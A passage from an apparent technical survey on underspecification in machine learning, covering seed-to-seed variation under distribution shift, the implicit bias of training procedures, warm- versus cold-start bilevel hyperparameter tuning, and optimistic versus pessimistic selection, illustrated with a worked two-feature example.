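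Their main image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of a much larger model called BiT. The BiT copies shared their initial training and differed only in the final stage. All the copies learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The stress tests used artificially degraded ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

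| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread depends heavily on the shift. On pixelated images, the spread for ResNet-50 is more than twenty times the ordinary spread, but on images with changed brightness it is about three times. The larger model is more accurate everywhere, yet its copies differ more than ResNet-50's on two of the four stress tests.

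Models with similar accuracy can also make different predictions. Two ResNet-50 models give different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs, even though their accuracy on ObjectNet barely varies. Because that accuracy is 26%, many of the ObjectNet disagreements must be between two wrong answers.

The medical imaging results rest on less data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease and tested them on only 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the ordinary test set ($p=0.007$). The predicted probabilities of two copies were about equally reliable on familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. They also tested whether the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more than chance would explain within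 each of four skin types. Only one type gave a low p-value, 0.03, and with four tests chance alone would produce one that low about 11% of the time.

For their genetic study, they built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Each model used a different choice of variants to represent clusters of nearly collinear ones. The models performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants outside that group. The rank correlation between performance on the two populations was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. A standard rule for choosing the representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the others.

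In one language experiment, the model BERT was trained from scratch five times, and each result was fine-tuned 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 fine-tuned models had an accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary test data, but their accuracy varied far more on most of the stress tests. One stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue. Accuracy on HANS was almost uncorrelated with ordinary accuracy (rank correlation 0.07).

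D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the same five models to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured the correlation between each model's tendency to associate occupations with men or women and US employment figures. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, whereas scores on the rating task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. In a related task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same initial training run tended to have similar gender associations, so fine-tuning didn't erase differences from the earlier stage.

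### Recent measurements in language models and robustness

Training a large language model many times is expensive, so repeated runs are mainly available for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the ten runs, for models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between two runs' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

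The runs first became more alike as they all learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, while they were learning to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction loss fell throughout, so the models improved even while they diverged.

Fehlauer and colleagues used text like the training data, so they did not measure differences under shift. The runs differed most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a shift towards text with more rare words would probably increase the average difference.

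Some systems show only a modest spread. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a language model to act as a tutor and measures how well its students do afterwards. Over three seeds, the students' accuracy was 72.2% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task, and 64.4% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points on unfamiliar kinds. Three runs are too few to show whether the spread is larger on unfamiliar kinds of task. If the true spreads were equal and the scores normally distributed, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur more than a quarter of the time.

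Certified robustness is at the other extreme. It is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change to the input alters the model's prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst model. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of ImageNet accuracy, in which 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. Certified robustness is a harsher test than a new camera or accent because it takes the worst case over small changes to each input.

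### Accuracy on the line

The main contrary evidence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They evaluated more than 3,000 models on ordinary test data and on shifted data. They applied the probit transform (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function) to the accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary test accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance among 1,060 models trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, and 98.4% among 162 classifiers of satellite images tested on later years.

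Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. Where such a line holds, the model with the best ordinary accuracy is also close to the best on the shifted data.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, most clearly on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides in which models detect tumours and are tested on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten runs, so random seeds don't fully explain it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) compared a varied set of classifiers on the same dataset and found no correlation between accuracy at the training hospitals and at either of two other hospitals.

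Camelyon17 belongs to WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. Excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, the standard deviation between repeated runs averages 2.6% on shifted data, only slightly more than the 2.0% on unshifted data.

### What reconciles the findings

Miller and colleagues discuss D'Amour and colleagues' work and see no clear contradiction with their own. One reason is that ordinary accuracy can predict shifted accuracy well across architectures but poorly across seeds. Suppose a varied collection of models has accuracies on shifted data with a standard deviation of 15 points. A line that predicts these from ordinary accuracy and explains 98% of the variance still leaves a standard deviation of about 2 points around it. That is close to the spread on pixelated images between copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds. Such copies differ so little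 in ordinary accuracy that it is almost no help in ranking them on shifted data. On ObjectNet, for example, ordinary accuracy is a good predictor across different models, but the rank correlation across copies of ResNet-50 was only 0.22.

The two-feature example shows how much depends on which models an experiment compares. Its training error is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$ and its shifted error is $(w_1-w_2-1)^2$. Three families of weights give three different patterns under the same shift:

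- For weights $(c,0)$, both errors equal $(1-c)^2$, so any improvement on training data carries over fully.
- For weights $(1-c,c)$, which make up the solution set, the training error is always zero and so reveals nothing about the shifted error.
- For weights $(0,c)$, the training error falls from 1 to 0 as $c$ rises from 0 to 1, while the shifted error rises from 1 to 4.

The third pattern also appears in real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of Camelyon17 models with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within a single underlying network, more passes tended to raise accuracy slightly at the training hospitals and lower it at the new one. When they pooled all the networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, this trend disappeared, and the models differed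 only in accuracy at the new hospital. They also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets.

The kind of shift matters as much as the choice of models. Miller and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in a simple setting. The two classes have labels $y=\pm1$, and the inputs of each class are normally distributed around $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A classifier whose weights point in the direction $\hat\theta$, also of length 1, then satisfies

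$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\hat\theta\cdot\Delta,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. Two classifiers with the same accuracy on $P$ can differ on $Q$ only through the last term. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction $\Delta$ makes $\hat\theta\cdot\Delta$ about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. With the values in their simulation, including $d=100{,}000$, the last term is typically about 0.05, which changes an accuracy of 90% by about one percentage point. If $\Delta$ pointed directly against $\hat\theta$, the term would be about $-16$ and the classifier would get almost everything wrong. So the line holds for shifts that have nothing to do with the particular model, and breaks down for targeted shifts like the one against a random-features network.

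The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy also weakens when a shift adds variation in directions where the training data barely vary, because models with equal accuracy can have very different weights in those directions. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary accuracy explained 44% of the variance in shifted accuracy when the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 93% when the noise followed the natural variation of the images.

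Unlike the data in the seed experiments, WILDS training data usually come from several domains, such as different hospitals or cameras. A model can't fit all of them by using a feature that is reliable in only one. In the two-feature example, a second training domain with $x_2=-x_1$ would rule out every solution except $(1,0)$. The WILDS baselines also use validation data from additional domains to choose among models. Even so, on Camelyon17 the standard deviation between runs is 6.4 points at the new hospital and 5.2 at the training hospitals, so using several training domains doesn't always remove the variation between runs.

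Group size complicates the comparison because small groups give noisier scores. One of the two datasets left out of the WILDS average measures the accuracy of toxic-comment detectors on the worst demographic group. The standard deviation of accuracy is 3.6 points on that group and 0.1 on the whole test set. If a model is right on 56% of a group of 500 comments, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Ginjala and colleagues checked for this effect by enlarging their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The confidence interval for one model's gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. In their case, a small test set did not cause the variation between seeds.

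A large test set can hide the opposite problem. Suppose only a tenth of the test inputs in the two-feature example have opposite features and the rest look like the training data. For weights $(0,c)$, the error over all test inputs falls from 1 at $c=0$ to 0.36 at $c=0.8$, then rises slightly to 0.40 at $c=1$. Up to $c=0.8$, progress on the training data seems to carry over to the test set. But on the tenth with opposite features, the error rises from 1 to 4 as $c$ goes from 0 to 1.

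Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of standard benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. In a dataset of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

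Searching for negative correlations could turn them up by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used different models to find a subset and to test it. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while subsets of the most often misclassified images showed only a weak one. A hospital would not necessarily receive only the harmful kind of image, though patients with certain conditions of the lung lining were more common in the X-ray subset. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that the line appears because popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts in misleading features.

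Wrong training labels can cause models with higher ordinary accuracy to tend to have lower accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added label noise to handwritten digits whose colour was weakly related to the label, and to satellite images. With enough noise, models that fitted every training example showed a negative correlation between the two accuracies. On the satellite images, stopping training before the models fitted the wrong labels kept the correlation positive.

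## Which solution the training procedure delivers

The random seed affects where a training run ends, as do the update rule and the scale of the input features, whose effects are systematic. Together with the starting weights, the update rule and feature scale produce the implicit bias of training. This bias can be described exactly for linear models with squared loss.

### Gradient descent on least squares

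Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w)=2\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w^\top x-y)\,x\big],$$

an average of the training inputs weighted by their prediction errors. Every step is therefore a combination of training inputs. The free directions of the solution set are perpendicular to all training inputs, so no step has a component along them.

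Suppose training starts at $w_0$ and ends at a solution $\hat w$. Any other solution is $\hat w+v$ for some free vector $v$. Since $v$ is perpendicular to $\hat w-w_0$,

$$\|\hat w+v-w_0\|^2=\|\hat w-w_0\|^2+\|v\|^2 .$$

So $\hat w$ is the solution nearest to the starting point, and if training starts from zero, it is the solution with the smallest norm. Vicol and colleagues prove this for every convex quadratic loss that has a minimum, provided the step size is small enough.

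In the two-feature example, the gradient is $2(w_1+w_2-1)\,(1,1)$, so both weights always change by the same amount. Training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which has a shifted error of 1.

Other starting points give other solutions, all with zero training loss. Training from $(a,b)$ ends at $w_2=(1-a+b)/2$, which has a shifted error of $(1-a+b)^2$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, shifted errors between about 0.74 and 1.30 are typical.

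### A change of units

Now suppose we measure feature 2 in units that make its values three times larger, such as feet instead of yards. The prediction on training data is then $(w_1+3w_2)\,x_1$, and the minimum-norm solution is $(0.1,\,0.3)$. Feature 2 contributes $3\times0.3=0.9$ of the prediction. At test time the prediction is $0.1x_1-0.9x_1=-0.8x_1$, and the shifted error rises from 1 to $(-1.8)^2=3.24$.

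Tripling feature 2 makes the gradient for $w_2$ three times as large, so $w_2$ grows three times as fast. Each unit of $w_2$ also moves the prediction three times as far, so the combined effect is ninefold. When feature 2 is scaled by $c$, it contributes a share $c^2/(1+c^2)$ of the prediction, and the shifted error is four times the square of that share. For $c=\tfrac13$, the error is 0.04. Nine exact copies of feature 2 would have the same effect as tripling it.

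The change of units adds no information and is unrelated to the shift. If the true rule were $y=x_2$, the same tripling would reduce the shifted error from 1 to 0.04. Engineers often standardise features to a common variance, which makes the units irrelevant and here restores $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but this convention is also chosen without knowledge of $Q$.

Changing the update rule also changes the solution. Sign descent, a simplified form of the popular optimiser Adam, moves every weight by the same amount per step, whatever the size of its gradient. With feature 2 tripled, sign descent starting from zero reaches $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Feature 2 then contributes three quarters of the prediction, and the shifted error is 2.25.

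These results depend on an exact tie. With the slightly noisy copy of feature 2 described earlier, gradient descent eventually reaches the only solution, $(1,0)$, in any units, but this can take many steps. In the original units and with a step size of 0.1, the distance to the solution halves in under two steps along the steep direction but in about 700 along the nearly flat one. A short run from zero therefore still ends close to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

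### Simple features in neural networks

Neural networks show a related bias even when solutions are not exactly tied. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated classification data from two hidden features and varied both how well each predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input. Linear models weighted the two features almost optimally. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the amplified feature, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. In images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a standard image classifier relied too much on the larger shape's colour.

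Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles made no difference. According to the 2026 work, an analysis of the networks' weights shows they also learn features of the photographs, so a network can contain a feature that its predictions hardly use.

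Which solution training delivers depends partly on how fast it learns each feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under a simple data model, very wide networks learn a misleading feature faster than the useful one early in training if the misleading feature is frequent and stronger. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that this order depends on the optimiser. In the linear networks it analyses, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update so that all features grow at the same rate.

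Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel whose position also revealed the label. They tested it on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. The network relied more on the digit when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and more on the pixel when trained with Muon. When they made the pixel brighter, training with Muon gave better digit recognition than training with SGD. This resembles the change of units in the two-feature example, because the brightness of a misleading feature determines which algorithm does better.

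In a second experiment, networks learned to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also handled the unseen combinations, while the Muon network had memorised each training pair separately. All these experiments are small and run in minutes, so they don't establish how Muon behaves in large language models.

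The amount of training data also affects which solution a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. That description includes a fixed number of bits for the model, plus some bits per example for the labels it predicts poorly. If a complex model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description after 10,000 examples. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched between features as the theory predicted.

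More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a more reliable feature. It can also make the network less robust by moving it to complicated cues specific to the training environments, such as watermarks. When two models tie exactly, neither needs fewer bits per label than the other, so by this account training still favors the simpler one, however much data there is.

### Cold start and warm start

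In a bilevel problem, the inner training run and the way the outer algorithm reuses its result each have an implicit bias. Vicol and colleagues compare the two standard procedures. Both use the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the hyperparameters $\lambda$.

Cold start repeats three steps:

1. Reset the weights to $w_0$ and train them to convergence under the current $\lambda$.
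2. Calculate the hypergradient at the resulting weights.
3. Move $\lambda$ a small step against the hypergradient and discard the weights.

Warm start keeps the weights:

1. Calculate the hypergradient, with inner training starting from the current weights.
2. Move $\lambda$ a small step against it.
3. Train the current weights under the new $\lambda$, often for fewer than ten steps, and keep the result.

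Warm start is much cheaper. Cold start needed 1,000 to 10,000 inner steps for each outer step in the experiments of Vicol and colleagues.

To describe where the procedures can come to rest, let $r(\lambda,w)$ be the weights that inner training under $\lambda$ reaches from $w$. In both cases the final $\lambda^*$ minimises the validation loss, but the final weights $w^*$ satisfy different equations:

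$$\text{cold start: } w^*=r(\lambda^*,w_0)\qquad\qquad \text{warm start: } w^*=r(\lambda^*,w^*).$$

The cold-start equation determines the weights once $\lambda^*$ and $w_0$ are known. The warm-start equation requires only that further training leaves the weights unchanged, so every member of $S(\lambda^*)$ satisfies it. The member that warm start returns depends on the whole sequence of earlier hyperparameters. If $S(\lambda)$ has exactly one member for every $\lambda$ and inner training runs to convergence, the two procedures give the same result.

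Cold start also has a bias in the hyperparameters when several values of $\lambda$ reach the same lowest validation loss. Vicol and colleagues prove that it ends at the one nearest to the initial $\lambda_0$ if the inner and outer objectives are quadratic, the hypergradients are exact and inner training restarts from zero. Under these conditions the inner solution is a linear function of $\lambda$ plus a constant, so the validation loss is a convex quadratic in $\lambda$, and the argument for gradient descent on least squares also applies to $\lambda$. Cold start therefore favours values near the engineer's first guess, which may not be a good one for $Q$.

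### Truncated hypergradients and flat directions

The hypergradient depends on how the inner solution moves when $\lambda$ changes. Calculating this involves inverting $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which is too big to invert for a large model. The exact hypergradients in the theorem use a pseudoinverse, which exists even when several solutions are equally good. It inverts $H$ along curved directions and gives zero along exactly flat ones.

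Practical algorithms approximate the inverse with the first $K$ terms of a series,

$$H^{-1}\approx\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H)^j ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the correct value is $1/h$, and the truncated series gives a fraction $1-(1-\alpha h)^K$ of it. In the two-feature example with a noisy copy, the curvatures are about 4.01 and 0.01. With $\alpha=0.1$ and ten terms, the series gives 99% of the correct value along the steep direction and 1% along the nearly flat one.

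If a hyperparameter mainly moves the solution along a nearly flat direction, the truncated hypergradient misses almost all of its effect. Models with nearly equal training loss can also differ most on $Q$ along these directions, so even validation data that distinguish these models would have little influence on $\lambda$. Differentiating through $K$ steps of inner training, the other common method, gives the same result for quadratic losses, because a few steps of gradient descent barely move the weights along a flat direction.

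Vicol and colleagues show that the approximation can determine which of several equally good hyperparameters the algorithm returns. They adjusted the labels of 13 synthetic points so that a regression model trained on those points would pass through one real point. Many sets of labels achieve this. Each truncation length gave a different set, and longer series gave smaller labels. Truncated conjugate gradient, another standard approximation, gave clearly different labels.

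### Information that leaks into the weights

The largest differences between cold and warm start appeared in dataset distillation, which compresses a dataset into a few synthetic examples. The synthetic examples are the outer variables, and the inner problem trains a classifier on them alone. The outer objective is that classifier's loss on the original data. Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy on the original data, first with one synthetic image and then with ten.

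| Procedure | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 / 89.1 | 33.2 / 83.0 | 17.6 / 46.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 / 97.5 | 88.2 / 94.2 | 50.3 / 59.8 |
| Fresh model retrained on the final warm-start data | 12.9 / 17.1 | 7.0 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 8.9 |

All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy. With one synthetic image on MNIST, warm start reached 90.8%, but a fresh model trained on that final image reached only 12.9%. The image had a "soft" label, which can spread its weight over several digits. Under cold start this label settled on a mixture of three digits, which is consistent with about 30% accuracy, whereas under warm start it kept changing, so the classifier learned about all ten digits over time.

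Under warm start, the classifier learns things about the original data that the final synthetic image does not contain, even though it never trains on those data directly. Each update of the image carries some information about the original data, and the weights retain part of it after the image changes again. In a two-dimensional demonstration, two synthetic points traced out the boundary between two rings of data during training, and the network ended up separating the rings almost as well as one trained on the original data. No single pair of positions that the points occupied was enough to train a fresh network to do this.

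The two-feature example can reproduce the effect in two steps. Suppose a synthetic training set has $x_2=\lambda x_1$, with $\lambda=\pm1$ and labels $y=x_1$ as before. Training from zero under $\lambda=1$ ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If $\lambda$ then changes to $-1$, the solutions satisfy $w_1-w_2=1$, and further training moves the weights to the nearest one, $(1,0)$, which fits both versions of the data. A model trained from zero under $\lambda=-1$ alone ends at $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which has an error of 1 when the features are equal.

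When the losses are quadratic and inner training runs to convergence, each warm-start update moves the weights to the nearest point of the current solution set. Vicol and colleagues point out that cycling through several such sets in this way is the Kaczmarz algorithm, a method for finding a point that lies in all of them. The weights can therefore end up fitting many past values of $\lambda$ at once.

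With a warm start, a validation score describes one particular set of weights. If half the validation data in the two-step example have equal features and half have opposite ones, the warm-start weights score 0 and the fresh model scores 0.5, with the same $\lambda$. An engineer who reports the final $\lambda$ as the result of tuning, or later retrains with it on more data, therefore has no reason to expect the same performance.

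The score may be too optimistic even for the weights themselves, because information from the validation data influenced them. Vicol and colleagues warn that warm start can overfit the validation set in this way even with only a few hyperparameters. An engineer who deploys the weights therefore needs separate test data to evaluate them.

The leak also occurs with more ordinary hyperparameters. Vicol and colleagues tuned a linear transformation of the inputs to a classifier trained on only 50 examples. On MNIST, validation accuracy was 84.9% with cold start, 92.8% with warm start and 9.2% after retraining with the final warm-start transformation. Retraining doesn't always hurt performance. They cite Luketina and colleagues (2016), who tuned weight penalties and noise levels during training and found that a model retrained from scratch did better than the one trained during tuning.

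The bilevel structure can also have a useful bias. El Khoury and colleagues found in synthetic experiments that, with suitable initial weights, it led the inner networks to learn new features and perform better. Their theory doesn't cover this effect.

### Selection maps

Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, make the training algorithm's choice among tied solutions part of the bilevel problem. A selection map $\phi(\lambda,w)$ takes the hyperparameters and the current weights and returns a critical point of the training loss, meaning weights at which its gradient is zero. If $w$ is already a critical point, the map must return $w$ itself. The two levels then become

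$$\min_\lambda\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\phi(\lambda,w)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w\; L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda).$$

The solution of this problem is a pair $(\lambda,w)$ at which neither level's gradient points to an improvement. Optimistic and pessimistic selection break ties by validation loss, whereas a selection map can break them as the training algorithm does. Arbel and Mairal consider the selection map more realistic for hyperparameter tuning, because inner training has no access to the validation data.

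Their main example of a selection map is the end point of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the two-feature example it is

$$\phi(a,b)=\Big(\tfrac{1+a-b}{2},\;\tfrac{1-a+b}{2}\Big),$$

which sends $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and leaves every point with $a+b=1$ where it is. After the change of units, gradient flow defines an equally valid map, and from zero it leads to the solution with a shifted error of 3.24. A selection map makes the problem precise, but the selected model can still be a bad one for $Q$.

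To guarantee that gradient flow always converges and that its end point varies smoothly with $\lambda$, Arbel and Mairal make several assumptions:

- The training loss has continuous third derivatives, and its gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights change. Networks with ReLU activations violate this because ReLU has a kink at zero.
- The training loss grows without limit as the weights do. The two-feature loss violates this because it stays at zero along the whole solution line. A small penalty on squared weights enforces the condition, but in this example it also removes the ties.
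- The loss has the parametric Morse–Bott property. Near any critical point, the set of all pairs $(\lambda,w)$ with zero training gradient must be a smooth surface. Its dimension must equal the number of hyperparameters plus the number of directions in which the loss has zero curvature. Small changes in $\lambda$ then cannot turn a line of solutions into a single point.

Without the Morse–Bott property, the selected model can jump as a hyperparameter changes, as happens when a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is added to the two-feature example. Suppose gradient flow starts from $(1,0)$. With $\lambda=0$ it stays there, and the shifted error is 0. With any positive $\lambda$, however small, it converges to $w_1=w_2=1/(2+\lambda)$, and the shifted error is 1. The selected model therefore has no derivative at $\lambda=0$, so the hypergradient is undefined there.

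Under the three assumptions, Arbel and Mairal prove that the selection is differentiable wherever it leads to a local minimum. If the current weights are a local minimum, the selection's derivative is given by the pseudoinverse formula that Vicol and colleagues use for exact hypergradients. The common method of differentiating through a limited number of training steps therefore solves the new problem only approximately, but the error vanishes as the number of steps grows. Adding a correction term based on the pseudoinverse removes the error without extra steps, provided the algorithm converges and its final weights are a local minimum.

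Later work drops the requirement that inner training reach a minimum. Masiha and colleagues describe a proposal by Jiang and colleagues to evaluate the validation loss at the output of a prescribed training algorithm, because there may be no practical algorithm that finds the global minimum of a general nonconvex loss. They then smooth this loss with random noise to optimise it.

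## Choosing hyperparameters against the worst equally good model

A selection map scores hyperparameters by the model that one particular training run delivers. Optimistic and pessimistic selection instead use the best and the worst member of the solution set:

$$\varphi_o(\lambda)=\min_{w\in S(\lambda)}L_V(w),\qquad \varphi_p(\lambda)=\max_{w\in S(\lambda)}L_V(w).$$

Optimistic selection picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest $\varphi_o$, and pessimistic selection picks the one with the lowest $\varphi_p$. If $\lambda_o$ is an optimistic choice, then

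$$\min_\lambda\varphi_o(\lambda)\;\le\;\min_\lambda\varphi_p(\lambda)\;\le\;\varphi_p(\lambda_o),$$

as Apaydin Ustun and colleagues point out. The first inequality holds because the lowest loss in $S(\lambda)$ can't exceed the highest, whatever $\lambda$ is. The second holds because $\lambda_o$ is one of the candidates in the pessimistic search. The right-hand side is the validation loss an engineer risks by choosing $\lambda$ optimistically and then getting the worst model from training.

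### A cap on the second feature

The two-feature example needs a hyperparameter before either score has anything to choose. Let $\lambda$ cap the second weight, so that $0\le w_2\le\lambda$, and leave $w_1$ free. The training loss is still zero wherever $w_1+w_2=1$, so $S(\lambda)$ is the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(1-\lambda,\lambda)$. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the validation cases have opposite features, $x_2=-x_1$, and the rest have equal ones. A model on the segment makes no errors on the equal cases and has a squared error of $4w_2^2$ on the opposite ones. Its validation loss is therefore $4pw_2^2$, and

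$$\varphi_o(\lambda)=0,\qquad \varphi_p(\lambda)=4p\lambda^2 .$$

The optimistic score is zero for every cap because $(1,0)$ is always in the solution set, so it can't be used to choose between caps. Choosing by the pessimistic score gives $\lambda=0$, which leaves $(1,0)$ as the only solution.

For $p=0.1$, the table compares both scores with the validation loss of the model that gradient descent reaches when started at zero. Both weights grow equally until $w_2$ reaches the cap, after which only $w_1$ grows. Training therefore ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ if the cap is at least $\tfrac12$, and at $(1-\lambda,\lambda)$ otherwise.

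| Cap $\lambda$ | Optimistic score | Loss of the delivered model | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The usual practice of scoring the delivered model would also pick $\lambda=0$ here. But it can't distinguish a cap of 0.5 from a cap of 1, and if training started from $(1,0)$, it would score every cap zero.

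Pessimistic selection can also fail to distinguish between caps. If $p=0$, every model on the segment has zero validation loss, so both scores are zero for every cap. Pessimistic selection also needs a hyperparameter that can exclude the bad models. If the true rule is $y=x_2$ instead, the validation loss on the segment is $4p(1-w_2)^2$, and the worst model is $(1,0)$, which no cap on $w_2$ removes. The pessimistic score is then $4p$ for every cap between 0 and 1, while the optimistic score is $4p(1-\lambda)^2$, which is lowest at $\lambda=1$, the correct choice.

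A compromise is to minimise a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic scores. Stein and Zemkoho (2026) call this partial cooperation in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*. With the original rule $y=x_1$, any positive weight on the pessimistic score gives $\lambda=0$. With the rule $y=x_2$, any positive weight on the optimistic score gives $\lambda=1$.

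### A useless predictor with a perfect optimistic score

Ties can cause more harm in decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor by the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. Suppose a predictor estimates the travel times of two routes and a planner takes the route with the lower estimate. The predictor's weights are the outer variables, and the planner's choice is the inner problem.

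If the true times are 10 and 20 minutes, a predictor that outputs zero for both routes makes both look optimal. Optimistic scoring assumes that the planner takes the 10-minute route. It assumes the faster route for every other pair too, so a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs zero gets a perfect score. Pessimistic scoring assumes that the planner takes the 20-minute route, so a predictor gets the 10-minute score only if it ranks the faster route first.

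The zero predictor works for any decision problem with a linear cost. If the predicted cost vector is zero, every feasible decision ties on predicted cost, and the best of them under the true costs is the true optimum. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites work that uses pessimistic formulations to handle such ties, with applications in path planning.

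### When no best hyperparameter exists

Optimistic selection minimises over both $\lambda$ and $w$, so it is a single constrained minimisation. Pessimistic selection has three levels because it takes a minimum over $\lambda$ of a maximum over $w$, where $w$ must itself minimise the training loss. Even scoring a single $\lambda$ requires searching the whole solution set.

There may also be no best $\lambda$ to find. In the two-feature example, replace the cap with a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ and keep $w_2$ between 0 and 1. For any $\lambda>0$ the only solution is again $w_1=w_2=1/(2+\lambda)$, and the pessimistic score is

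$$\varphi_p(\lambda)=p+(1-p)\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda}\Big)^2 .$$

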